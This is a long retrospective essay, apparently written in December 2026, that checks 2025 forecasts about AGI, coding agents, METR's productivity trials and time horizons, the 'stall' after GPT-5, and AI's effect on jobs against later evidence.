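Roose's change of definition doesn't affect his forecast that a company would claim AGI, because that depends on what companies say, including Brockman's statement, and not on how Roose defines AGI. It does affect his implied forecast that AGI itself would arrive in about 2026. He can say that this came true on time under the new definition, but with only a few weeks left in the year, nobody had shown that it had come true under the old one.

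The old definition is the right one for judging the forecast, because it is the one his readers had at the time. In early December the forecast was not yet due, but it was on course to be wrong. That should not count heavily against him, because he had mentioned 2026 only in passing and admitted that his timeline could be wrong by a decade.

### Marcus's reply to Klein

Gary Marcus gave several reasons for his "almost zero", and some look much better than others after 21 months.

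One criticism was that Klein had relied too much on insiders. Marcus argued that AI companies benefit from the belief that AGI is imminent, because it helps justify their valuations, and that they had fooled many officials without technical training. This is still a good reason for caution, since Brockman made his claim while launching a product. But a motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false, and ARC Prize, which was not selling Astra, also measured a very large improvement.

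He argued mainly that language models lacked abilities any AGI would need. They could not reliably apply abstract ideas to new cases, reason with those ideas, keep track of people and things without making up facts, or understand complex sentences. He had published the same list in a 2001 book, and he thought none of the problems on it had been properly solved in the quarter-century since. As an example, he cited the reasoning model o1-mini, which failed at multiplying very long numbers, something a good scientific calculator does easily.

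The ARC-AGI-3 results are strong evidence against the first two items. Astra had to work out games it did not know, and ARC Prize found that it invented a compact algebraic shorthand to record the rules and plan its moves. Marcus could reply that this is unusually easy in games with fixed rules. He could also point out that he has long advocated neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, and that Astra did well partly by writing symbols for itself. Still, Astra is a language model, and he had doubted that language models were the right path.

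His complaint about made-up facts holds up better, because Astra still produced them on two tests. The Next Web reported that Astra's hallucination rate was 51% on a knowledge test by the research firm Artificial Analysis, down from 92% for its predecessor. On OpenAI's own test the rate was 4.2%, so it depends heavily on the questions and how hallucinations are counted.

Marcus was too confident about experts. He allowed that AI might soon replace average people in some tasks, but said replacing the best humans within a few years was "not going to happen". AI systems have since beaten world-champion debaters in the persuasion experiments. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. AGI Society notes that the proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra and still needed independent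 scrutiny. If that proof or Alpöge's holds up, Marcus will have been badly wrong about mathematics, though neither would show that AI could replace the best people in most fields.

Marcus also objected that Klein had barely discussed the evidence against imminent AGI, including the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. That criticism of the episode was fair, even though GPT-4.5 proved a poor guide to what came next. On a smaller point, Marcus had praised Buchanan for urging humility about when AGI would come. Klein emailed him to say he thought Buchanan had meant humility about what to do. Marcus added the correction to his post and said Klein might well be right.

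Marcus had set out three possibilities: developers would achieve all the missing abilities at once, they would achieve some within two to three years and others later, or AGI was impossible. He thought the second was by far the most likely, and it describes the period to December 2026 rather well. But it does not justify an estimate of "almost zero", because developers who have achieved some of the abilities quickly might achieve the rest before March 2028.

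Neither Klein's forecast nor Marcus's is due yet. If Brockman is right, AGI came six months before the earliest date Klein's sources gave, but his word is not enough to establish that it has arrived. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher whom Roose had quoted on short timelines, proposed ten very different tasks and agreed that a system completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus pointed to those tasks again when he answered Huang in September 2026.

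## Can AI agents do the work the columns described?

The columns of March 2025 made several claims about AI doing particular jobs, which are easier to check than whether AGI has arrived. Roose wrote that software engineers were telling him AI did "most of the actual coding" for them, and that they increasingly felt their job was to supervise it. Ludditus' *Not everyone is dumb regarding AI. But many are* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Roose also cited Jared Friedman, a partner at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, as saying that a quarter of the accelerator's current start-ups were using AI to write nearly all their code.

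Klein's example was a report he had asked Deep Research to write on the tension between James Madison's constitutional system and today's polarised national parties. He said that within minutes it produced work at least as good as "the median" of what the teams he had worked with could produce within days. He also repeated the forecast that machines would write most code by the end of 2025 or 2026.

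In January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". A couple of weeks later Kevin Weil, the company's chief product officer, said 2025 would be the year ChatGPT started "doing things in the real world for you". According to The New Yorker's *Why A.I. Didn’t Transform Our Lives in 2025*, his examples were filling out online forms and booking restaurants.

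### Why did agents disappoint in 2025?

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, wrote that New Yorker article in December 2025 and concluded that agents had failed to live up to their hype. In his summary of the article, *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, he acknowledged that agents had become impressively good at programming but said that nobody had produced an equivalent for other kinds of work. In one of his examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website.

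Newport quoted two people to explain this and treated them as broadly in agreement. Gary Marcus told him that language models would never deliver what the companies had promised. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the industry had overpredicted and that this would be the "Decade of the Agent". But Karpathy thought the forecasts were too early, while Marcus thought developers were using the wrong technology, so better agents in 2026 would count against Marcus's view but not Karpathy's.

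Programming went so much better than everything else probably in part because a computer can check a program by running it. Developers improve their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this technique has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

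Newport was too hard on Altman in one respect. He wrote that coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code had become adept "in previous years", but Platformer notes that Anthropic only released Claude Code in 2025. Agents did start working alongside programmers that year, as Altman had predicted. Whether they changed what companies produced is much less clear, and the most careful experiment of 2025 provided little support for Altman's prediction.

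### METR's developer trial

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers between February and June 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to.

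Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited generative AI for each of the 246 tasks. When it was allowed, programmers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most of those who used AI chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and ran it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

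The researchers divided the average time with AI allowed by the average time without it, adjusting for task difficulty. Allowing AI made tasks take 19% longer, so a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. The programmers had expected it to take about 76 minutes, and after the study they still believed it had taken about 80. The researchers also asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the result, and their predictions were even further off.

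The trial weakens Roose's evidence, because he relied on programmers' accounts of their own work, and in those same months skilled programmers were wrong about whether AI was helping them. It does not refute his engineers, who told him that AI wrote most of their code, not that it made them faster. A programmer can have AI write most of a program and then spend more time correcting it than it saved.

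The start-ups Jared Friedman described were also building products from scratch, whereas the projects in METR's trial averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. The programmers in the trial already knew their codebases well, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warned against concluding that AI was useless in other settings or that later models would have the same effect.

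In August 2025 METR began a larger study, and METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Programmers | Tasks done | Effect of AI on time taken | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the original trial | February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the original programmers | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new programmers | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

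Both later intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect. METR called the data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put people off. Some programmers ran several agents at once, so they could not say how long each task had taken.

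METR concluded that AI was probably saving these programmers more time than its experiment had measured, but could not say how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis, supports this. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, the sort they were tempted to hold back from the experiment.

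### The jump in coding agents

Many programmers noticed a sudden improvement in AI coding tools in November 2025. Paul Ford, a writer who used to run a software consultancy, described it in a February 2026 New York Times column that Willison (2026) quotes. Ford wrote that the tools were often useful but "halting and clumsy" before November. Afterward, Claude Code could run for an hour and produce whole websites and apps that might be "flawed, but credible". He used it to finish side projects that had sat in folders for a decade or longer.

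Ford, who was using a plan that cost $200 a month, put prices on some of this work. He would have paid someone else $25,000 to rebuild his personal website. He would once have charged $350,000 to clean up and present a friend's large, awkward data set, enough to pay a product manager, a designer and two engineers for four to six months.

Ford is better placed than most to judge the results, because he used to estimate software costs for a living. But his figures overstate what the work was worth, because when software becomes cheap, people make things they would never have bought at the old price. Someone willing to spend a weekend making a website might not have paid $25,000 for it. Ford also said he got these results only "when the stars align" and his prompts worked.

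Paul Taylor, writing in the London Review of Books in 2026, distinguished programming from other work much as Newport had. He thought people were still discussing what AI might do in medicine, law and banking, but that in programming "the technology works".

### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR's "time horizon" is the best-known attempt to measure this progress across many models. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times. Agents usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%.

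A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at two hours is an average across tasks, not the chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

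Horizons have grown very quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, estimated that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It put o3, the model Tyler Cowen called AGI, at about 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, twice as long as the leading model from two months earlier. But Understanding AI pointed out that METR's confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours.

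The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. To find the length at which an agent starts to fail, METR needs tasks that the agent can't do, and METR (2026) said in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few left. When an agent passes nearly every task, the estimate depends on a handful of long ones, and small choices in the analysis can change it a lot. In March, for example, METR (2026) reported that fixing a statistical mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May it warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

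On 20 November 2026 METR released an update with much longer tasks. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), relaying a report in The Information, wrote in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

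But a week's work on METR's tasks is easier than a week's work in most jobs. METR gives people and agents self-contained tasks with clear instructions, and it compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project. Most employees rely on earlier conversations and on knowing how their team does things. This difference may be why agents did well on METR's tests in 2025 but slowed down programmers who had known their projects for years.

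Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also objects that few of the tasks punish mistakes, that none involves working with other agents, and that METR timed a small and, he argues, biased sample of people. He thinks the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He is right that nobody should convert a time horizon directly into a share of someone's job. But if METR's testers were too slow, every model's horizon would be too long, and the new models would still be far ahead of the old ones.

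Data from AI companies also suggest that agents do less well on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that work inside OpenAI and Google is messier than the benchmarks and that agents there manage much shorter tasks. He found that the length of task agents at OpenAI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

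### How much code does AI write?

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code was AI-generated, according to an opinion piece in the Observer. He later told Platformer that he had not written a line of code himself in more than six months and that coding was effectively "solved" for the kind of work he does. Cherny was describing his own product, and engineers at his company know it unusually well.

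AI's share across the whole software industry was probably much lower. In February, METR estimated that Claude Code accounted for about 4% of the changes programmers saved to GitHub, a popular site for storing and sharing code. That is far below "most code", though the figure excludes all other AI tools, and agents improved a good deal during the rest of the year.

People can also write more code without getting more done. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, explained that this did not mean eight times as much research, because researchers also have to choose experiments and interpret the results. He calculated that coding agents had more than doubled Anthropic researchers' effective output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his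 colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion.

That assumption matters because AI can produce longer code that does nothing extra. Becker and colleagues had criticised earlier studies on the same grounds for counting lines of code. Still, Newsroom America reports that another METR study in November 2026, much of it redacted, suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That is a large effect, though only a quarter of what one might infer from the raw code count.

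Programmers' own estimates are less convincing. People surveyed by METR (2026) said AI tools made them about three times as fast, and their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Looking back, they thought AI had already increased that value 1.3 times in March 2025. The programmers in METR's trial also believed that spring that AI was helping them, but it was slowing them down. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they remembered the trial's result.

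Roose's description of programming is partly borne out. It was probably true of some engineers in March 2025, but it fits 2026 much better. The forecast that Klein reported is also partly borne out. Anthropic says that AI now writes most of its code, but nobody has shown that AI writes most code in general, and only a few weeks of 2026 remain. Altman's forecast is partly borne out too. Programmers were using agents at work in 2025, but the evidence that agents greatly increased any company's output comes from 2026.

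### Research reports

Klein's praise for Deep Research cannot be checked. He gave his impression of one report on one subject and did not describe any blind comparison with human work. Roose broadened this in his column into a judgement on Deep Research's "outputs" in general, compared with the human researchers Klein had worked with.

Later tests give some idea of how well AI does this kind of work. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Designing a useful evaluation is demanding, though, and the median researcher on a podcast might fail at it too. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This task is closer than programming to what Klein wanted, because a good report on Madison depends on telling strong arguments from weak ones.

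AI has made more progress on research where it can measure its own results. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to beat a record from March 2026. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no real progress. The newer GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. METR estimated, very roughly, that people needed 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% improvement.

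These gains are small, but the volunteers had already found most of the easy improvements. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI models' ideas were usable in principle, although many were not very original. One might expect roughly the same from a competent junior researcher. A year earlier, the models had contributed nothing.

A written report is riskier to delegate, because nobody can check its quality by timing it. Astra still often invented facts on one knowledge test, and an editor has to find such mistakes before a report saves any work. A year after Klein's experiment with Deep Research, the description of The Ezra Klein Show's *How Quickly Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?* (2026) called the release of agents a new pivot point in the history of AI, but said it was not yet clear whether they made users meaningfully more productive.

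### Everyday errands

Filling out a form can be harder for an agent than writing software, because the agent has to read the screen correctly and click in the right place. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer visually than for software tasks, partly because models were bad at perceiving what was on the screen. At that ratio, an agent that could handle two-hour software tasks would manage only one to three minutes of work on a website. This makes ChatGPT Agent's trouble with the drop-down menu less surprising.

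People were also slow to adopt the products. OpenAI and Perplexity, an AI search company, both released browsers that could act on web pages for their users, but the Observer reported in April 2026 that neither had attracted many users. OpenAI's Instant Checkout, a shopping feature, produced disappointing results in a pilot with Walmart.

Walmart did better with Sparky, a chatbot in its own app. About half of the app's users had tried it, and their average orders were 35% larger than other customers'. Sparky may not have caused the difference, since people planning a large order may be more likely to ask for help. Advising shoppers is also a much more modest job than the one Weil had in mind.

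Weil's forecast for 2025 did not come true. By September 2026 Astra could operate ordinary software, although its AutomationBench score suggests it still struggled with multi-step work. Language models seem to be gaining the ability later than Weil forecast, as Karpathy expected, rather than being incapable of it, as Marcus claimed.

Thomas Friedman predicted that every nurse, soldier and teacher would have a personal AI agent. This had not happened by December 2026, but he gave no date, so the prediction can't be checked against a deadline. It also depends on more than the technology. Before every nurse could have an agent, hospitals would have to trust agents with patients' records and decide who is responsible for their mistakes.

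## Did AI progress slow in mid-2025?

In August and September 2025, about five months after Klein and Roose made their forecasts, many people decided that AI had stalled and that the talk of near AGI had been hype. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which disappointed many users, and news outlets were repeating a claim that 95% of companies' AI pilots failed.

### The GPT-5 launch

Sam Altman had promoted GPT-5 for months before its release on 7 August, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025). He told reporters it was "a significant step along the path of AGI", IEEE Spectrum reported. At the launch he compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student, and said GPT-5 was like "a legitimate Ph.D-level expert in anything", Smith (2025) reported in Fortune.

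Users soon posted examples of GPT-5 making simple mistakes in maths and geography, and many wanted GPT-4o back. Altman admitted to some early glitches and restored the older models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). Some of the trouble came from how OpenAI had packaged GPT-5, which was a collection of models with software that chose between them. Some models answered almost at once, while others spent longer reasoning, so somebody who asked a quick question could easily get a fast model and never see what the best one could do.

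Reviewers were milder. The programmer Simon Willison called GPT-5 his new favourite model but "not a dramatic departure from what we've had before", according to The Edge Singapore. The main gains were in things like cost and speed, according to *GPT-5 failed the hype test*. These gains matter a good deal to OpenAI's finances, but they are not what people expect from a model with doctorate-level knowledge of every subject.

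### The 95% figure

On 18 August, Estrada (2025) wrote in *MIT report*, a Fortune article, that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. Her source was *The GenAI Divide*, a report from NANDA, an MIT project on AI agents. For the report, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. They counted how many organisations had reached each stage of adopting AI.

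| Stage reached | General-purpose chatbots | Custom or task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

The famous 95% comes from subtracting the 5% in the last cell from 100%. But 80% of the organisations had never piloted a custom tool, so they could not have failed at it. A quarter of those that had run a pilot succeeded. Challapally and colleagues made the same mistake as the journalists when they wrote of a "95% failure rate". They also claimed that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from AI, although by their own count 40% had successfully implemented a chatbot.

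A custom tool counted as a success only if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. This standard is demanding, and it is also subjective because it relies on interviews rather than company accounts. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that projects that broke even, or that were going to pay off the following year, would have counted as failures.

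He also thinks that the 5% came from the 52 interviews alone, which would make it two or three companies. Challapally and colleagues called their figures "directionally accurate" and warned that sample sizes varied. But few people could read the warning when the story spread, because the report had to be requested through an online form. According to LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what’s going wrong?* (2025), the Wharton professor Kevin Werbach complained that the researchers had not explained how they arrived at 95%.

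Wiblin's most serious charge is that all four authors were working on AI agents and recommended agent systems, including NANDA, to fix the failures they had found. They did not disclose this as a conflict of interest. But Wiblin overstates the success of custom projects when he says that a quarter of them "rapidly turn a profit". The standard included productivity gains as well as profit, and if 52 organisations took part, only about ten had run a pilot, so his figure is no better a statistic than 5% of 52.

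The survey covered a single six-month period, so even a much better one could not have shown that AI progress was slowing. Challapally and colleagues blamed tools that could not remember feedback or fit into the way people worked, not the quality of the models. They also found that staff at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 44% of respondents said AI was scaling across their organisation, up from 38% a year earlier.

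### The sceptics' arguments

Newport made the best case for a slowdown, without relying on the 95% figure, in *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, published five days after the GPT-5 launch. He traced the excitement about AGI to a 2020 paper by OpenAI researchers, which found that language models improved predictably as developers made them larger and trained them on more data. GPT-3 and GPT-4 seemed to confirm this. If the pattern held, companies could reach AGI by spending more.

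Then making models bigger seemed to stop producing large improvements. OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI trained on 100,000 chips, was not much better than its competitors. So the companies turned to what Newport calls post-training, which means refining an existing model with reinforcement learning or letting it use more computing time on hard questions. He compared this to tuning up a car instead of building a faster one. Later that month he told NPR that making models bigger "has stopped working across the board" (NSPR, 2025).

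Newport knew that GPT-5 had beaten earlier models on many benchmarks, but he doubted that benchmarks measured what people cared about. Apple researchers had found that reasoning models' scores fell to zero once puzzles became complex enough. Gary Marcus told Newport that he didn't hear many companies saying the 2025 models were much more useful to them than the 2024 ones. Benchmark scores can't refute Marcus's point, which makes it the hardest of the sceptics' points to answer.

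Marcus (2025) argued in *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking*, published in The New York Times on 3 September, that the scaling laws were only past trends that people had projected into the future, not laws. He wrote that Grok 4 had received 100 times as much training as Grok 2 but was only moderately better. In his view, language models lack "world models", meaning internal representations of how things work. He said that in chess, for example, the models still tried illegal moves however many games they had trained on. He wanted governments and investors to fund other approaches, including systems that start out with basic concepts such as time, space and causality.

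In an essay prompted by GPT-5's launch, Marcus argued that the model showed "decisively" that the gains from scaling had slowed. But Newport described GPT-5 as mostly an attempt to refine recent post-trained products and combine them into one. If Newport was right, GPT-5 was a poor test of what a much larger model could do, and Orion and Grok 3 were better evidence for Marcus's argument.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu, who researches China and AI for his family office, made a different argument from these two, though they are often grouped with them. In their op-ed of 19 August, which New Savanna's *NYTimes on AI* (2025) quotes at length, they wrote of "extraordinary leaps" since 2022 and did not think AI had stalled. They complained that Silicon Valley had become so fixed on AGI that it was neglecting what existing AI could already do. Chinese companies,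 meanwhile, were putting AI into hospitals, electric cars and the messaging app WeChat.

This argument would hold even if AGI were close, since people can benefit from today's tools while they wait. Schmidt and Xu doubted that it was, and cited a survey in which more than three-quarters of 475 respondents thought current approaches were unlikely to lead to a breakthrough. Fortune (2025) nevertheless listed the op-ed among the warning signs of a bubble, along with GPT-5's reception and the vast spending on data centres. But a bubble wouldn't show that progress had stalled, since investors can overpay for a technology that is improving quickly, as they did for internet companies in the 1990s.

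### What the scores show

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so that models tested on different sets of benchmarks can be compared. The last column shows each gain divided by the time since the model in the row above was released.

| Model | Released | ECI | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
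| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | About 10 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | About 13 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | About 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.4 | About 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | About 17 |

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best available score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. GPT-5 was a fairly small step, and people had reason to find it underwhelming. But it came less than four months after o3, and the rate of improvement between the two models was still slightly faster than the rate before April 2024. From GPT-5 to Astra, the score rose by about 16 points a year.

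The rates for the shorter steps are rough because Epoch adjusts its scores slightly between editions, and a half-point difference changes the rates noticeably. They are still hard to reconcile with a stall. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, notes that GPT-5 was right in the middle of the faster recent trend.

A shortage of chips was a better reason to expect a slowdown than GPT-5's reception, and it worried people who took short timelines seriously. According to Wiblin, more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement came from giving them more time to think. The world had enough chips to go from no thinking to a minute of it, but not from one minute to 100.

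Developers could instead do more reinforcement learning, but it is very inefficient. The model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and then learn only whether its final answer was right. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written several analyses of AI scaling, estimated that reinforcement learning might be only a millionth as efficient as training on human text.

If these limits had been firm, progress should have slowed in 2026, but by Epoch's measure it did not. In a February 2026 update, 80,000 Hours gave some reasons the limits might be weaker than they looked. Ord had calculated what the best models cost to run when new, but Epoch replied that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. In late 2024, for example, OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question to pass a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-1, and a year later it got the same result for $11.

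Some researchers also told the charity that reinforcement learning had given models new abilities, as well as making them more reliable at things they could already sometimes do. Older models almost never completed software tasks that take a person more than about ten minutes, however long they had to think. Newer models can often complete tasks that take a person hours.

### Why it felt like a stall

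OpenAI had been releasing its improvements gradually. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI, a very large gap, but o3 had already covered 21 of those points by April 2025. If OpenAI had released nothing between March 2023 and August 2025, GPT-5 would probably have amazed people as much as GPT-4 did. Instead, OpenAI released o1, o3-mini, o3-mini-high, o4-mini and several other models, with names that most people found confusing, and then gave the name GPT-5 to a product that was slightly better than the last of them.

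Newport wrote that nobody had needed a bar chart to see that GPT-4 was a leap. That is true, but the leap was obvious partly because people had waited so long for it.

The improvements were also mainly in areas such as maths, where most users were unlikely to notice them. AI companies had hoped that training models to reason about maths and code would make them better at everything else too, just as training them to follow instructions had made them more helpful with almost every kind of request. But the gains from reasoning did not spread in this way, and models that were much better at maths still could not reliably book a flight on their own. A senior employee at one AI company told Wiblin that he now expected AGI later, because this result closed off one route to very rapid progress.

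Models also don't learn on the job. A new employee usually becomes much more useful over the first few months, but a model still makes the same mistakes months later. Companies told Challapally and colleagues something similar, and this is probably the most believable finding in their report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought that models were becoming impressive at the rate optimists had predicted, but useful only at the slower rate pessimists had predicted.

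So Marcus had a point about usefulness. METR's trial from the same spring found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. But customers seemed to find the products useful. At the start of 2025, a group of forecasters who were optimistic about AI predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year. According to Wiblin, they reached $30 billion. The same forecasters' benchmark predictions were about right on average.

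Expectations changed significantly, but less than the headlines suggested. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date for AGI moved back just over two years, from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later. Even the earlier date was more than three years after Klein's two-to-three-year forecast ended.

The mood then reversed again. Coding agents had improved sharply in November 2025, and in early February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released major new models on the same day. A Google engineer reported that Claude Code had built, in an hour, a prototype of a system whose design her team had spent a year exploring. On 29 January, 80,000 Hours had recorded its explanation of the long timelines of 2025. It had to add its February update because experts were already shortening those timelines.

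The charity was not sure that the technology had sped up. It suggested that models might instead have crossed a threshold at which they became worth using. Steady progress can have such a sudden effect. An agent that must get 20 steps right in a row, and cannot recover from a mistake, finishes the job only about 12% of the time if it gets each step right 90% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 82% of the time. An improvement of nine percentage points per step might therefore make the agent worth paying for.

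80,000 Hours thought people had probably overreacted in both directions. It is not neutral, since it had made a popular video about the AI 2027 scenario, and Wiblin admitted he was not very confident in his explanation. But he discussed the arguments for long timelines at length before rejecting the claim that progress had stopped.

### How the sceptics' forecasts did

In *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* (December 2025), Piper reviewed predictions for the year and was struck by how badly those based on "vibes" had done. She argued that people who dislike AI tend to assume it must be incompetent or useless, though whether it works is a separate question. She was equally critical of people who like technology and therefore expect AI to make everyone richer without much disruption.

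Her criticism explains the appeal of the 95% figure better than it explains Newport's or Marcus's views. They gave technical reasons, some of which also worried people inside the AI companies, so it is fairer to judge them by their predictions.

| Writer | Forecast | Time given | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newport | Programming and academia change dramatically | Next few years | Partly borne out |
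| Newport | AI tools make steady but gradual advances | Next few years | Not yet due |
| Ed Zitron, to Newport | AI is a $50 billion market | Coming years | Not borne out |
| Marcus, to Newport | AI is a $50 billion market, maybe $100 billion | Coming years | Not borne out |
| Marcus | AGI by 2027 is a remote chance | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Marcus | Neurosymbolic AI "may well" eclipse pure scaling | End of the decade | Not yet due |
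| Schmidt and Xu | Applying existing AI starts a "flywheel" of public enthusiasm | None | Not checkable |
| Wallace-Wells | AI probably won't remake the world | None | Not checkable |

Newport presented his forecasts as what would follow if the moderate critics were right, though he clearly sympathised with them. The first forecast is partly borne out, because programming has changed about as much as he expected. His statement that AI "may not massively disrupt the job market" can't be checked, because "may not" allows for either result. His title and Klein's 2023 question about a wall aren't forecasts either, though AI had got much better by late 2026.

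The revenue forecasts did worst. Zitron, a technology analyst and podcaster, predicted a maximum without a deadline, so revenue above it at any time would prove him wrong. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The Business Times put OpenAI's at more than $40 billion. Together these slightly exceed even Marcus's upper figure, but annualised revenue projects a short period over a whole year, so the two companies had not yet taken in that much. Zitron and Marcus can still say that AI is not a trillion-dollar market.

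In *We're already living in the post-A.I. future* (2025), a newsletter published the day after Schmidt and Xu's op-ed, Times writer David Wallace-Wells accepted that AI might "change the world" but doubted that it would "remake it". No one can measure the difference between the two. Schmidt and Xu's flywheel depends on whether people follow their advice. By July 2026, Schmidt and Xu were writing about the risk of social unrest and mass unemployment, according to Chief Organizer's *A Tech Turncoat on AI Boom* (2026).

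Marcus's AGI forecast is slightly softer than the "almost zero" he had given Klein in March, but it sounds more dismissive than his longer-term view. He told Newport that, with new techniques, AGI might be attainable as early as the 2030s. Metaculus forecasters were expecting it in 2033.

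## Did AI take the jobs?

By early December 2026 there was no sign of the mass unemployment that some people had predicted in 2025. But young people in AI-exposed jobs (those where AI can do or help with many of the tasks) had fallen behind others their age. Economists disagreed about how much of this gap was due to AI.

### The warnings of spring 2025

Ezra Klein's prediction was the mildest, because he said AI coding would affect the labour market but not when or by how much.

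On 28 May, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was much more specific. He told Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. "Could" makes this hard to prove wrong, but he also said that most workers were "unaware that this is about to happen", so it is fair to treat it as a forecast.

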